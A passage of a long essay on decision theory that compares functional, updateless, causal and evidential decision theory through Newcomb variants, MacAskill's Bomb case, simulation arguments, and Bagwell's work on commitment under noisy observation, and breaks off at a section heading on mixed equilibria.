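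A defender of FDT can accept that the agent should take both boxes there. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues for two-boxing in the case of the Scots and the English, because the agent's procedure has no influence on a forecast based on nationality. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, distinguishes "evidential" Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the forecast, from "functional" ones, where the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. Transparent Newcomb is functional but not evidential. Other problems may well be evidential but not functional, and FDT may well recommend two-boxing in those.

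MacAskill expects this reply and answers that it removes much of the motivation for FDT. That is true only if the appeal of one-boxing doesn't depend on the method of prediction. Neal thinks people intuitively favour taking both boxes once they picture a predictor who works from ordinary categories. He quotes Shafir and Tversky, who say the same about a predictor who is just an excellent judge of character. None of the three is defending FDT, so their agreement is better support for it. In the game-show experiments described earlier, one-boxing was also much rarer in the version that mentioned information about contestants, though that version differed in other ways. But committed followers of EDT, such as Ahmed, don't share the intuition, so MacAskill's point still holds for them.

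Demski also doubts that the statistician's forecast is completely independent of the agent's procedure. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale has something to do with why they two-box. If one of these readers supposes that her reasoning leads to one-boxing, perhaps she should suppose the same of the other readers. The statistician's figures for Scots would then be different, although Demski allows that the change might be too small to affect the forecast.

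With the usual prizes, even a small chance of affecting the forecast would be enough for an FDT agent to one-box. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for all Scots if more than half of them one-box, and the agent considers every possible share of one-boxers equally likely among the 90% of Scots who are not readers. If the readers all choose alike, their choice determines the forecast one time in nine, so an FDT agent would value one-boxing at about $110,000 more than two-boxing.

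Uncertainty about the method has a similar effect. If an FDT agent assigns a probability of just over 0.001 to the predictor simulating her perfectly, and otherwise thinks the forecast is independent of her decision procedure, she should take one box. So even if most predictors work from unrelated traits, FDT will recommend two-boxing only to agents who are almost certain that their predictor works that way, or who have less to gain from the opaque box.

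### Advice that changes suddenly

MacAskill's other objection is that FDT's advice can depend on arbitrarily small physical differences. It also has premises that are plausible one at a time:

1. FDT recommends two-boxing if a mere statistical regularity links the choice to the box's contents, and one-boxing if a predictor models the agent.
2. No sharp line separates a regularity from a predictor. Someone could start with a simple physical process and make it slightly more complex and more like a predictor at each step.
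3. A tiny change in the physical makeup of such a process shouldn't affect whether it is rational to take one box or two.

If FDT recommends two boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end, its advice must change somewhere in between, however small the steps are.

In a related example, some physical factor both makes people one-box and causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a variant, an onlooker checks whether the factor will make someone one-box and, if so, puts the money in. MacAskill expects supporters of FDT to treat the onlooker as a predictor and recommend one-boxing. He asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through another agent, who might barely understand what she is doing.

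*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the onlooker makes no difference. She is looking at the factor, which doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes with or without her. This seems a good answer to the example, but it doesn't deal with the gradual series, because the process there eventually reproduces the agent's reasoning.

Demski and another commenter, Vaniver, reply that sudden changes in advice are normal. If a traveller prefers the cheaper of two hotels and its price gradually rises, she will at some point switch to the other. Any theory that recommends the best option, including CDT and EDT, will behave this way.

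The comparison with hotels works only if one-boxing and two-boxing are about equally good where the advice changes. Let d be the part of the forecast's responsiveness that comes from its dependence on the agent's procedure. With the usual prizes, an FDT agent values one-boxing more than two-boxing by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If d rises smoothly along the series from 0 to 0.6, the figure for the simulator above, the advice changes when d reaches 0.001, where a mistake costs almost nothing, as at EDT's threshold. But if dependence is all or nothing, the difference in value jumps from −$1,000 to $599,000 in a single tiny step. The comparison then fails, because a one-cent rise in a hotel's price makes the hotel only slightly worse.

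An agent who is unsure where dependence begins will see a smooth change, because her probability that it has begun rises gradually. This helps in practice, but an agent who knew exactly how the process worked would still face an abrupt change, so FDT needs dependence itself to come in degrees.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if the predictor's model is imperfect or the agent isn't deterministic, the interdependence between the agent's choice and the prediction is "weakened, but not eliminated". They compare this to a calculator that might give a wrong answer because of a cosmic ray. The comparison explains how two copies of one procedure can sometimes disagree, but not how much a forecast depends on a procedure that the predictor only partly shares.

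Measuring that would require a general way of working out what else would change if the procedure's output changed, and FDT still lacks one. MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" for this reason. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that there are no good models for supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. He suggests the agent instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which is at least possible. This would presumably make a difference if the predictor relies on past behaviour, since a different kind of person would have behaved differently, but not if the predictor relies on birthplace. Demski defends FDT by arguing that CDT also relies on a causal structure that somebody has to supply. This is fair, though scientists have well-tested ways of finding out what causes what.

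MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. He describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator computes a different function from an ordinary one, but if the meaning is reversed, it computes the same function in different notation. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both machines contain the same calculation, whatever people take the sign to mean, so both depend on the same function. But if sharing a component is enough for dependence, the component a predictor shares with the agent might be large or trivial, and none of these writers offers a way to measure the difference.

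### A twin who reasons slightly differently

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate FDT with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who know that they reason in the same way. Suppose instead that two players both accept FDT, but neither has time to work out exactly what it recommends, so they take different shortcuts. They are then running two different procedures that both approximate FDT.

Taken literally, FDT now tells both players to defect. In a causal diagram of the game, arrows run from the ideal theory to each player's approximation of it, and from each approximation to that player's act. An FDT agent evaluates cooperation by setting the output of her own procedure to "cooperate", ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and following the arrows forward. They lead only to her own act. The other player's act stays the same, so defecting is better, even if the two players agree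 99% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the lookalike in Newcomb's problem, who predicts by consulting her own way of deciding. But if a predictor builds a rough model of the agent, the model depends on the agent's decision procedure, so changing the procedure's output can change the forecast. Functional decision theory could therefore recommend one-boxing against a crude model of the agent and two-boxing against a lookalike who predicts more accurately.

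An FDT agent might still give some probability to the other player's procedure being exactly the same as hers. Suppose she thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect if there is no exact match. With the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as before, she should cooperate only if her probability of an exact match exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. That is a high probability to give two people who developed their shortcuts separately. But Yudkowsky and Soares's twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, and each gains only $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. At those stakes, she should cooperate if the probability is just over 0.001. The near-twin argument is therefore strongest when mutual cooperation is only moderately better than mutual defection.

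Players who use different shortcuts for hard problems may still use the same procedure for easy ones, and textbook games like the Prisoner's Dilemma may be easy enough for this. Cooperation would still depend on the players' procedures matching exactly, which they have no obvious way to check.

The proposed remedy is to replace the intervention with a conditional probability. The agent asks how likely the other procedure is to output "cooperate" given that hers does. Suppose each player's approximation agrees with the ideal theory 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Before working anything out, the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The probability that the two procedures agree is then

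0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

This exceeds the game's break-even accuracy of 5/7, so she cooperates, which is worth 2.46 against 1.72 for defecting. If each approximation is right only 80% of the time, the probability of agreement falls to 0.68 and she defects. The advice changes at about 83%, where the two acts are equally good.

Using conditional probabilities would also answer the objection about the Scots and the English. The output of a participant's procedure is evidence about how people like her choose, so she would take one box against the statistician. However, this version of FDT loses much of what distinguished FDT from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, the output "smoke" may be evidence of the lesion. If the lesion affects how Susan makes decisions, the tickle defence fails and this version advises her not to smoke, which is the advice FDT was meant to avoid.

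The evidential kind of conditional may be the only one anyone can currently make precise. Demski commented that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, had so far produced only that kind.

### An agent who may be the simulation

CDT's usual argument for two-boxing assumes that the agent chooses after the boxes are filled. If the predictor simulates her thoughts in detail, she may not be entitled to assume this.

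Neal accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and couldn't tell from its own thoughts that it wasn't the real participant. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require such a simulation, because a choice can depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. Nobody can simulate a person this well, and Neal doubts that anyone ever will. A computer program deliberating in an artificial environment would be much easier to copy, but he sets that case aside as a different problem.

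Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real participant to end up rich in either case. If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the real participant $1,000,000. CDT therefore values one-boxing at

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

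more than two-boxing. She doesn't need to think the two possibilities equally likely. A probability of just over one in 1,001 that she is the simulation is enough.

In Neal's calculation, this figure doesn't depend on how often the real and simulated participants choose alike, because the gain and the loss are the same whatever the other participant does. Under EDT, however, each participant's choice is also evidence about the other's, so if they choose alike with probability R, one-boxing is worth $999,000 × R more than two-boxing.

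Errors that occur after the simulation are different. With the careless assistant described above, the simulated participant's choice makes a full box only 60 percentage points more likely. The advantage CDT assigns to one-boxing falls to $299,500, and it would disappear if the assistant were right only 50.05% of the time. Leslie saw no reason to distinguish a computer with a crude model of him from one with a perfect model but a faulty electricity supply. A follower of CDT who may be the simulation does have a reason, because the fault weakens the effect of her choice, whereas if the model is crude, it might be impossible for her to be the simulation.

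The argument also relies on her caring about the real participant. If she wouldn't care about the real participant after learning that she was simulated, only the case where she is real matters to her, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds that attitude hard to make sense of, partly because she never learns whether she is real or simulated.

On this reasoning, CDT gives the same advice as FDT about both the statistician and the simulator. The two theories would disagree about a predictor who worked out the agent's choice without creating a mind. FDT would still recommend one-boxing, because the predictor would be computing the same function as the agent. Neal would treat such a predictor like one who uses categories, and take both boxes.

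### Three simulations and a majority vote

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and use the majority result. Neal considers a case with three simulations, in which the real and simulated participants all choose at random, each taking one box with the same probability, p. The predictor fills the opaque box if at least two of the simulated participants take one box.

Always one-boxing earns $1,000,000. Suppose each participant instead two-boxes with a small probability, e. The real participant gains $1,000 whenever she two-boxes, which adds 1,000 × e dollars on average. She loses the million only if two simulations two-box in the same trial, which has a probability of about 3 × e². For small enough e, the gain is larger than the loss. The best value of e is about 1/6,000, so each participant should one-box with a probability of about 0.99983.

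This is worth only eight cents more than always one-boxing, because the extra prize is small compared with the million. With prizes of $1 and $3, the best policy is to one-box about 94% of the time, which yields about three cents more than the $3 from always one-boxing. Neal thinks even a gain of eight cents refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice.

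Each participant can reach this policy from her own point of view. With probability 1/4 she is real, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. With probability 3/4 she is a simulation, and her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000. The expected gain and loss are equal when p is about 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret the result of her random draw.

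Neal's formula also allows a much worse outcome. If she expects the others to always two-box, her vote can't change the majority, and she should two-box too. CDT can therefore endorse a policy that earns only $1,000, even though she knows she may be one of the simulations.

### Recovering the policy that was best in advance

Cooper and colleagues explore how far this approach extends by asking when a follower of CDT, with suitable beliefs about who and where she might be, can end up with the policy she would have considered best before the problem began. They judge policies in advance by evidential standards, so one-boxing is the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

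They begin with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that this predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. Overall, the box is full 75% of the time for one-boxers and 25% of the time for two-boxers.

The agent now has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes up. "Halfers" keep the probability of each side of the coin at 1/2, which gives her a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give tails more weight because it produces two choosers instead of one, which raises that chance to 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

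The views give different advice when the prizes are closer in value. With $1 and $3, one-boxing is the best policy in advance if the predictor is right more than 66.7% of the time. A thirder who follows CDT switches to one-boxing at this accuracy, but a halfer does so only at 75%. If the predictor is right 70% of the time, the halfer takes both boxes and averages $1.90, though she would average $2.10 by one-boxing.

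In more complicated problems, the other party may respond to the agent's policy in a less simple way. Cooper and colleagues represent the response as a dependence function, F(p), which gives the probability that another party cooperates if the agent cooperates with probability p. In their main example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and has to cooperate both times for it to count. She is more indecisive than Dorothea, so that

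F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can reproduce this function by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion, follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. This makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she assigns probability 1/7 to being real. With the payoffs in the example, always cooperating and always defecting are each worth about 2.08, while the best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, is worth about 2.19. Under that policy, what Dorothea would lose by cooperating if she is real exactly balances what she would gain if she is simulated, so CDT permits it.

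Cooper and colleagues prove that this works exactly whenever F is a certain kind of polynomial. In a second version of the example, F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. If F is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it, and some policies that CDT permits in those models come ever closer to the best ones. If F is also differentiable, so that it has a definite slope at every point, the agent can use the slope at her chosen policy to set her beliefs about where she might be. CDT then permits every policy that was best in advance, though it may permit worse ones too.

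The method fails for some problems in which F jumps, such as when a predictor fills the box if and only if the player is at least 90% likely to one-box. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such cases, a follower of CDT can't always choose the best policy, whatever reasonable beliefs she holds about who she might be. They also assume that repeated choices by the same party are independent random draws, and show that their results need this assumption.

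In these works, the slope of F comes closest to measuring how much one party's choice depends on another's. But the slope isn't enough for FDT, because Cooper and colleagues take F from the agent's own beliefs, and a statistical correlation can produce the same curve as a shared procedure.

For the same reason, their method could lead a follower of CDT to one-box even against the statistician. She would have to believe that she might be part of a forecast based on library records. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, whether or not it simulates her. This suggestion is easier to accept for a detailed copy of her reasoning than for a list of the books she has borrowed.

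## Keeping to a policy after a visible prediction error

The best policy available in advance can still turn out badly on a particular occasion. A follower of CDT or EDT who sees this happening can abandon the policy, but a follower of UDT keeps to it because she already took that occasion into account when she chose it. One much-discussed objection to UDT and FDT is based on a case in which keeping to the policy kills the person following it.

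### MacAskill's Bomb

The case, called Bomb, comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left is free but contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated an agent to forecast whether she would choose Left or Right. The predictor would put a bomb in the Left box after forecasting Right, and would leave that box empty after forecasting Left. Such forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. In a note, the predictor explains that the forecast was Right, so there is a bomb in Left.

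The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and will never meet anyone else or face another choice that someone has predicted, so she has no reason to build or protect a reputation.

Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, because her choice can't remove the bomb and, since she can see it, is no evidence about whether it is there. Under FDT, she should take Left. An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's theory asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If her decision function's output were Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, the box would be empty and she would save $100.

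### When taking Left is the better policy

UDT reaches the same answer by comparing policies in advance, but only if the predictor is accurate enough. Suppose the simulation saw a bomb in Left, so that the forecast is about what the agent does when she sees one. Let e be the error rate and L the amount in dollars at which she values her life. If her policy is to take Left, she dies only when the predictor wrongly forecasts Right, so the policy costs e × L on average. Always taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is therefore better in advance if

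e × L < $100.

If she values her life at $10 million, the error rate must be below 1 in 100,000.

| Error rate | Average cost of taking Left | Cost of taking Right | UDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 | Right |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | either |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 | Left |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100 | Left |

(She could do very slightly better than always taking Right by taking it only when she sees a bomb. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, this would save her a tenth of a cent on average.)

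A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time is far too unreliable for UDT to recommend Left in Bomb. In Parfit's hitchhiker, UDT recommends paying even if the driver predicts only slightly better than a coin toss, because the agent could save her life for $1,000. Bomb requires a much more accurate predictor because the agent risks her life to save only $100. At MacAskill's error rate, UDT would recommend paying the $100 only if she valued her life at more than $10²⁶.

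### The argument from guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill uses Bomb to argue that FDT violates a basic principle of rational choice:

1. If an agent has no doubt about the state of the world or about what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.
2. The agent in Bomb has no such doubt. She knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100.
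3. She would much rather lose $100 than burn to death.
4. She should therefore take Right.
5. FDT tells her to take Left, so FDT is wrong.

If someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of what she sees, MacAskill replies that a similar principle could cover near certainty. A calculation supports him, since an agent who values her life at $10 million and chooses by her current beliefs will pay the $100 unless she is more than 99.999% sure that the bomb isn't there.

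Defenders of FDT reject Guaranteed Payoffs. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the hitchhiker violates it by paying the driver when she is already safe in town. An agent who leaves the visible $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb also violates it, so anyone who approves of these choices has already rejected the principle.

A critic could instead defend a weaker principle, that an agent should keep to a policy that now harms her only if she has already benefited from it. The hitchhiker's policy has saved her life by the time she has to pay, but the agent looking at the bomb has received nothing from hers. The principle would therefore allow the hitchhiker to pay and the agent in Bomb to take Right. It would also allow the agent in counterfactual mugging to keep her $100 after the coin lands tails. This objection is more persuasive because its supporters don't have to agree with CDT or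 EDT that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay.

Some critics want the stronger principle anyway. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. The predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for the agent. Under FDT, she should cut off her leg when the time comes, which Bentham's Bulldog calls crazy, since she is already awake. The predictor has made no mistake, and the policy has benefited her. The calculation has the same form as the hitchhiker's, with a leg in place of $1,000, so a reader who would pay the driver but keep the leg has to explain the difference.

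### A rare loss from a good bet

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that Bomb describes only the one case in 10²⁴ where taking Left goes wrong. In all the others, an agent whose policy is to take Left finds it empty and keeps her $100. The essay quotes Vaniver, who compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed, when we should judge them by the odds they faced when they boarded.

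But those passengers didn't know that their plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash and boards anyway because flying is usually safe. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that once the agent knows she is in the rare case, its rarity doesn't matter.

The passenger can turn back at the gate without making her other flights riskier, because the odds of a crash don't depend on a forecast of how she would respond to a warning. But if the agent in Bomb makes a similar exception, taking Left unless she sees a bomb in it, the predictor bases its forecast on that response. It will almost certainly predict Right, so she will almost always find a bomb and pay $100. This explains why UDT makes no exception for visible errors, but it doesn't show that taking Left is still rational once she has seen the bomb.

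Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises the same issue with less at stake. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who can predict refusal will usually not make the demand. Schwarz assumes the blackmailer predicts very well but not perfectly, so even a person who always refuses may receive a demand. He says that a person who has received one should pay, since not being blackmailed "isn't on the table" any more. He admits that neither side can prove its answer from premises the other would accept.

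Comparing results doesn't settle the dispute either, because the answer depends on who is included in the comparison. Suppose the predictor's error rate is one in a million, and a million people with each policy enter the experiment. Each person values their life at $10 million, and the predictor makes one error in each group, as expected.

| | Take Left on seeing a bomb | Take Right on seeing a bomb |
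|---|---|---|
| Number who see a bomb | 1 | 999,999 |
| Average cost to everyone who enters | $10 | about $100 |
| Average cost to those who see a bomb | $10 million | $100 |

UDT compares average outcomes among everyone who enters, and in that group people who take Left do better than people who take Right. CDT compares outcomes only among those who see a bomb, and there the people who take Left do far worse.

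MacAskill also objects to judging a choice by the probabilities the agent held beforehand. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By her earlier probabilities, avocado has the higher expected value, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that UDT ranks policies, and even by her earlier probabilities, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is better than "eat avocado regardless". UDT therefore lets her use what she has learned. It disagrees with ordinary updating only if her response to one observation affects what happens in other cases, as it does when a predictor has examined that response. In the sandwich case, nothing depends on a prediction of her choice, so UDT and ordinary updating both recommend hummus.

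### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left or an empty box. The calculation above assumed that she saw a bomb. If she saw an empty box, the predictor learned only what the agent does when Left is empty.

An agent can then take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the real agent nearly always finds Left empty, and she loses $100 in the rare case of an error. UDT recommends this policy, so it agrees with CDT and EDT that she should take Right and pay the $100 if she sees the bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that the theories then no longer disagree about Bomb.

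The predictor might also try to forecast what the agent will do, taking into account how the forecast affects what she sees. An agent who takes Right only if she sees a bomb will make either forecast come true. If the predictor forecasts Right, she sees a bomb and takes Right, and if the predictor forecasts Left, she finds the box empty and takes Left. The error rate no longer determines what she will find, so she needs to know the probability, m, that such a predictor would forecast Right.

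| What the predictor forecasts | Average cost of always taking Left | Average cost of taking Right only on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Her response to a bomb | e × L | (1 − e) × $100 |
| Her response to an empty box | e × L | e × $100 |
| What she will do given the forecast's own effect | e × L | m × $100 |

With MacAskill's error rate and a life valued at $10 million, always taking Left is better in the last row unless m is below 10⁻¹⁹. Under UDT, she should take Right on seeing a bomb only if she had been almost certain beforehand that the predictor would choose the forecast that saved her the $100.

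If the simulation also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares about the real person either way. If she expects to take Left, a real person with her policy would almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real person's box. If she expects to take Right, the real person would nearly always see a bomb too, so she is about as likely to be real as simulated, and the risk of dying by taking Left far outweighs the possible saving of $100. CDT can therefore endorse whichever choice she expects to make.

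Bentham's Bulldog blocks this reasoning by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she is real, and adds that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what happened to the real person anyway. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees thinks such self-interest is a problem for UDT. UDT assigns values to whole world histories without marking which person in them is "me", so it can't represent someone who cares only about herself, whether she turns out to be the real person or the simulation. For someone like that, taking Right may be correct.

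### If the predictor never errs

The forecast in Bomb's note is wrong only if the agent takes Left. A follower of CDT takes Right, so the forecast is correct and she should expect to see the bomb. An agent who is already certain that she will take Left can infer from the bomb that the predictor has erred.

She also has good reason to doubt what she believed about the predictor. Suppose she had allowed one chance in a billion that the predictor was tossing a coin. After she sees the bomb, a coin toss is about 500 trillion times as likely as a rare mistake by an accurate predictor. UDT still uses her original estimate, under which taking Left costs half a cent on average. It would have recommended Right only if she had originally put the chance of a coin toss above about 1 in 50,000. Few people could be sure enough of a real predictor to put the chance below that, so in practice UDT would usually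 recommend paying.

If the predictor can't err, taking Left is free, but an agent who would take Left never sees a bomb, so it is unclear what it means to ask what she should do when she sees one. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the question still makes sense, because a policy assigns a response to every observation, including those that never occur. A predictor can give the input "there is a bomb in Left" to a copy of the agent's procedure and check the output. On this view, the reader shouldn't assume that the situation in the story is real, because whether it is real depends on the agent's policy. Another commenter found this incoherent, because whatever is happening to an agent must be real.

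Demski asks for what he calls a "construction", a well-specified way of putting agents into the situation. If the predictor sometimes errs, repeating the experiment is enough, because eventually someone who takes Left will face a bomb. If the predictor is infallible, no construction can put someone who takes Left in that position. MacAskill's objection therefore requires a predictor that makes some mistakes, since otherwise no one who follows FDT dies, but few enough that taking Left is still the better policy. If a life is valued at $10 million, the error rate must be above zero and below 1 in 100,000.

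### Reading the theories as accounts of commitment

The two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, for example, the goal is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. He thinks FDT is mostly about which procedure is best for an agent to have, whereas CDT and EDT are about which act is right.

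He prefers "global" CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. A follower of this view can say that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma but that it is better to be a person who cooperates. In Bomb, she could say that when the predictor ran the simulation, it was best to be someone who takes Left, but that the right act now is to take Right.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes how a rational agent might end up one-boxing even if nobody can rationally decide to one-box. She binds herself before the forecast, when even CDT favours committing to one box, and this turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. When the boxes arrive, she takes one without deciding to. An agent in Bomb who had bound herself before the simulation ran could take Left in the same way.

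Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), proposes treating FDT and UDT as studies of which commitments to make. The agent makes a single commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Schmied claims that this leads to the same choices as FDT without requiring anyone to call them rational. In Schmied's version of Bomb, the predictor explicitly forecasts the agent's response to seeing a live bomb, and taking the other box would leave her with a few hours of glitter to clean up. The committed agent takes the bomb out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks it is an empirical question whether a human being could keep the commitment when that means taking a live bomb.

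This framing makes taking Left easier to understand, but it gives the same advice as UDT only if the commitment comes early enough. A follower of CDT makes a commitment for its effects, and committing today can't affect a forecast that a dead predictor made years ago. She therefore has no reason to make her commitment cover that forecast, whereas UDT tells her to act as if she had committed before it. Schmied thinks this difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough, but in Bomb it could determine whether she lives.

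Schwarz also doubts that general commitments of this kind are beneficial. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she forecasts that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people who would one-box in the original will probably get only $1,000. If agents are equally likely to face either problem, and the forecasts are equally accurate in both, those who would one-box in the original get $500,500 on average and those who would two-box get $501,000, however accurate the forecasts are.

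A commenter replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish one-boxers are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems. His example does count against a commitment to one-box whatever else might happen. A follower of UDT would instead consider both problems when first choosing her policy, and would two-box in the original problem if she thought the two equally likely. Her reason for taking Left in Bomb also depends on her having thought it unlikely enough that anyone would punish her for being disposed to take it.

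## Commitments that the other player sees imperfectly

The predictors in the earlier problems follow fixed rules. One leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts two-boxing, and another puts a bomb in Left if it forecasts Right, whatever they believed beforehand. A player with her own goals may instead discount a forecast that conflicts with what she already believed. A lender who gets a bad report about a customer she has trusted for twenty years may decide the report is mistaken and lend to him anyway. If the customer knows she would do this, the threat of a bad report gives him no reason to repay her.

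Economists have studied this problem most closely for commitments, where one player acts first and the other sees the act with some chance of error.

### The advantage of moving first

In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described two firms that sell the same product. If one firm sets its output first and the other sees it, the first can produce so much that the second does best by producing less. The game theorist Thomas Schelling later pointed out that a commitment like this helps only if the player who makes it can't reverse it and the other player reliably learns of it.

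The economist Kyle Bagwell built a small example of this kind. The leader either expands her output or holds it steady. The follower then either yields by cutting his own output or holds it steady. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) lists these payoffs.

| | Follower yields | Follower holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
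| Leader holds steady | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, holding steady is dominant for the leader, since it gives her one point more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and holds steady too, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees her move, he yields when she expands and holds steady when she doesn't. She therefore expands and gets 5, one point more than when they choose at the same time.

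### What slight noise does

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower sometimes sees the wrong act. Suppose he gets a signal that is wrong with probability ε, whichever act the leader chose. Bagwell looked for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. He concentrated on pure strategies, which involve no randomising. The outcome in which the leader expands and the follower yields can't be a pure equilibrium:

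1. Suppose it is an equilibrium for the leader to expand for certain.
2. The follower then knows that she has expanded. If the signal indicates that she held steady, he treats it as an error and yields anyway.
3. Since he yields whatever the signal is, the leader would get 6 by holding steady, compared with 5 by expanding.
4. She should therefore hold steady, which contradicts the first step.

In the only pure equilibrium, the leader holds steady, the follower ignores his signal and both get 4. This is true even if the signal is wrong only once in a million, so the slightest noise seems to eliminate the whole advantage of moving first.

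A mechanical responder would behave very differently. Suppose the follower is a machine that yields if the signal indicates expansion and holds steady otherwise. By expanding, the leader gets 5 × (1 − ε) + 3 × ε, or 5 − 2ε. By holding steady, she gets 4 × (1 − ε) + 6 × ε, or 4 + 2ε. Expanding is better if ε is below 1/4.

The calculation has the same form as Newcomb's problem. Expanding lowers the leader's payoff by one point whatever the follower does, and his yielding raises it by two points whatever she does. Expanding therefore raises her expected payoff if it makes him more than 50 percentage points more likely to yield. With the machine, the increase in probability is 1 − 2ε.

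### Why the two responders differ

The strategic follower combines the signal with what he already expected. In Bagwell's example, he gains one point by replying correctly to either act, so he yields if he thinks it more likely than not that the leader expanded. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, Bayes' rule gives three cases:

- If he was less than 1% sure beforehand that she would expand, he holds steady whatever the signal is.
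- If he was between 1% and 99% sure, he follows the signal, just as the machine does.
- If he was more than 99% sure, he yields whatever the signal is. For example, if he was 99.9% sure and the signal indicates that she held steady, he is still 91% sure that she expanded.

A follower who has real doubts about whether the leader will expand therefore gives her good reason to do so. But if he can work this out, he will stop doubting that she will expand. His signal will then no longer affect what he does, so his behaviour won't depend on what she does, even though the signal is as accurate as before.

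So far, it makes no difference which decision theory the leader accepts, because her act causes the signal. Suppose the follower instead relied on an equally accurate forecast made before the leader chose. A leader who accepts CDT would hold steady, while one who accepts EDT would expand if the follower acted on the forecast. But if the follower were already sure that the leader would expand, he would disregard a forecast that she would hold steady, and EDT would then recommend holding steady too.

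The same problem could arise in Parfit's hitchhiker. The break-even accuracy of 0.50025 depends on the driver acting on his reading of the woman's face. If he is sure that people like her always pay, he may give her a lift even if her face suggests that she won't, and her policy of paying then gains her nothing.

### The mixed equilibrium

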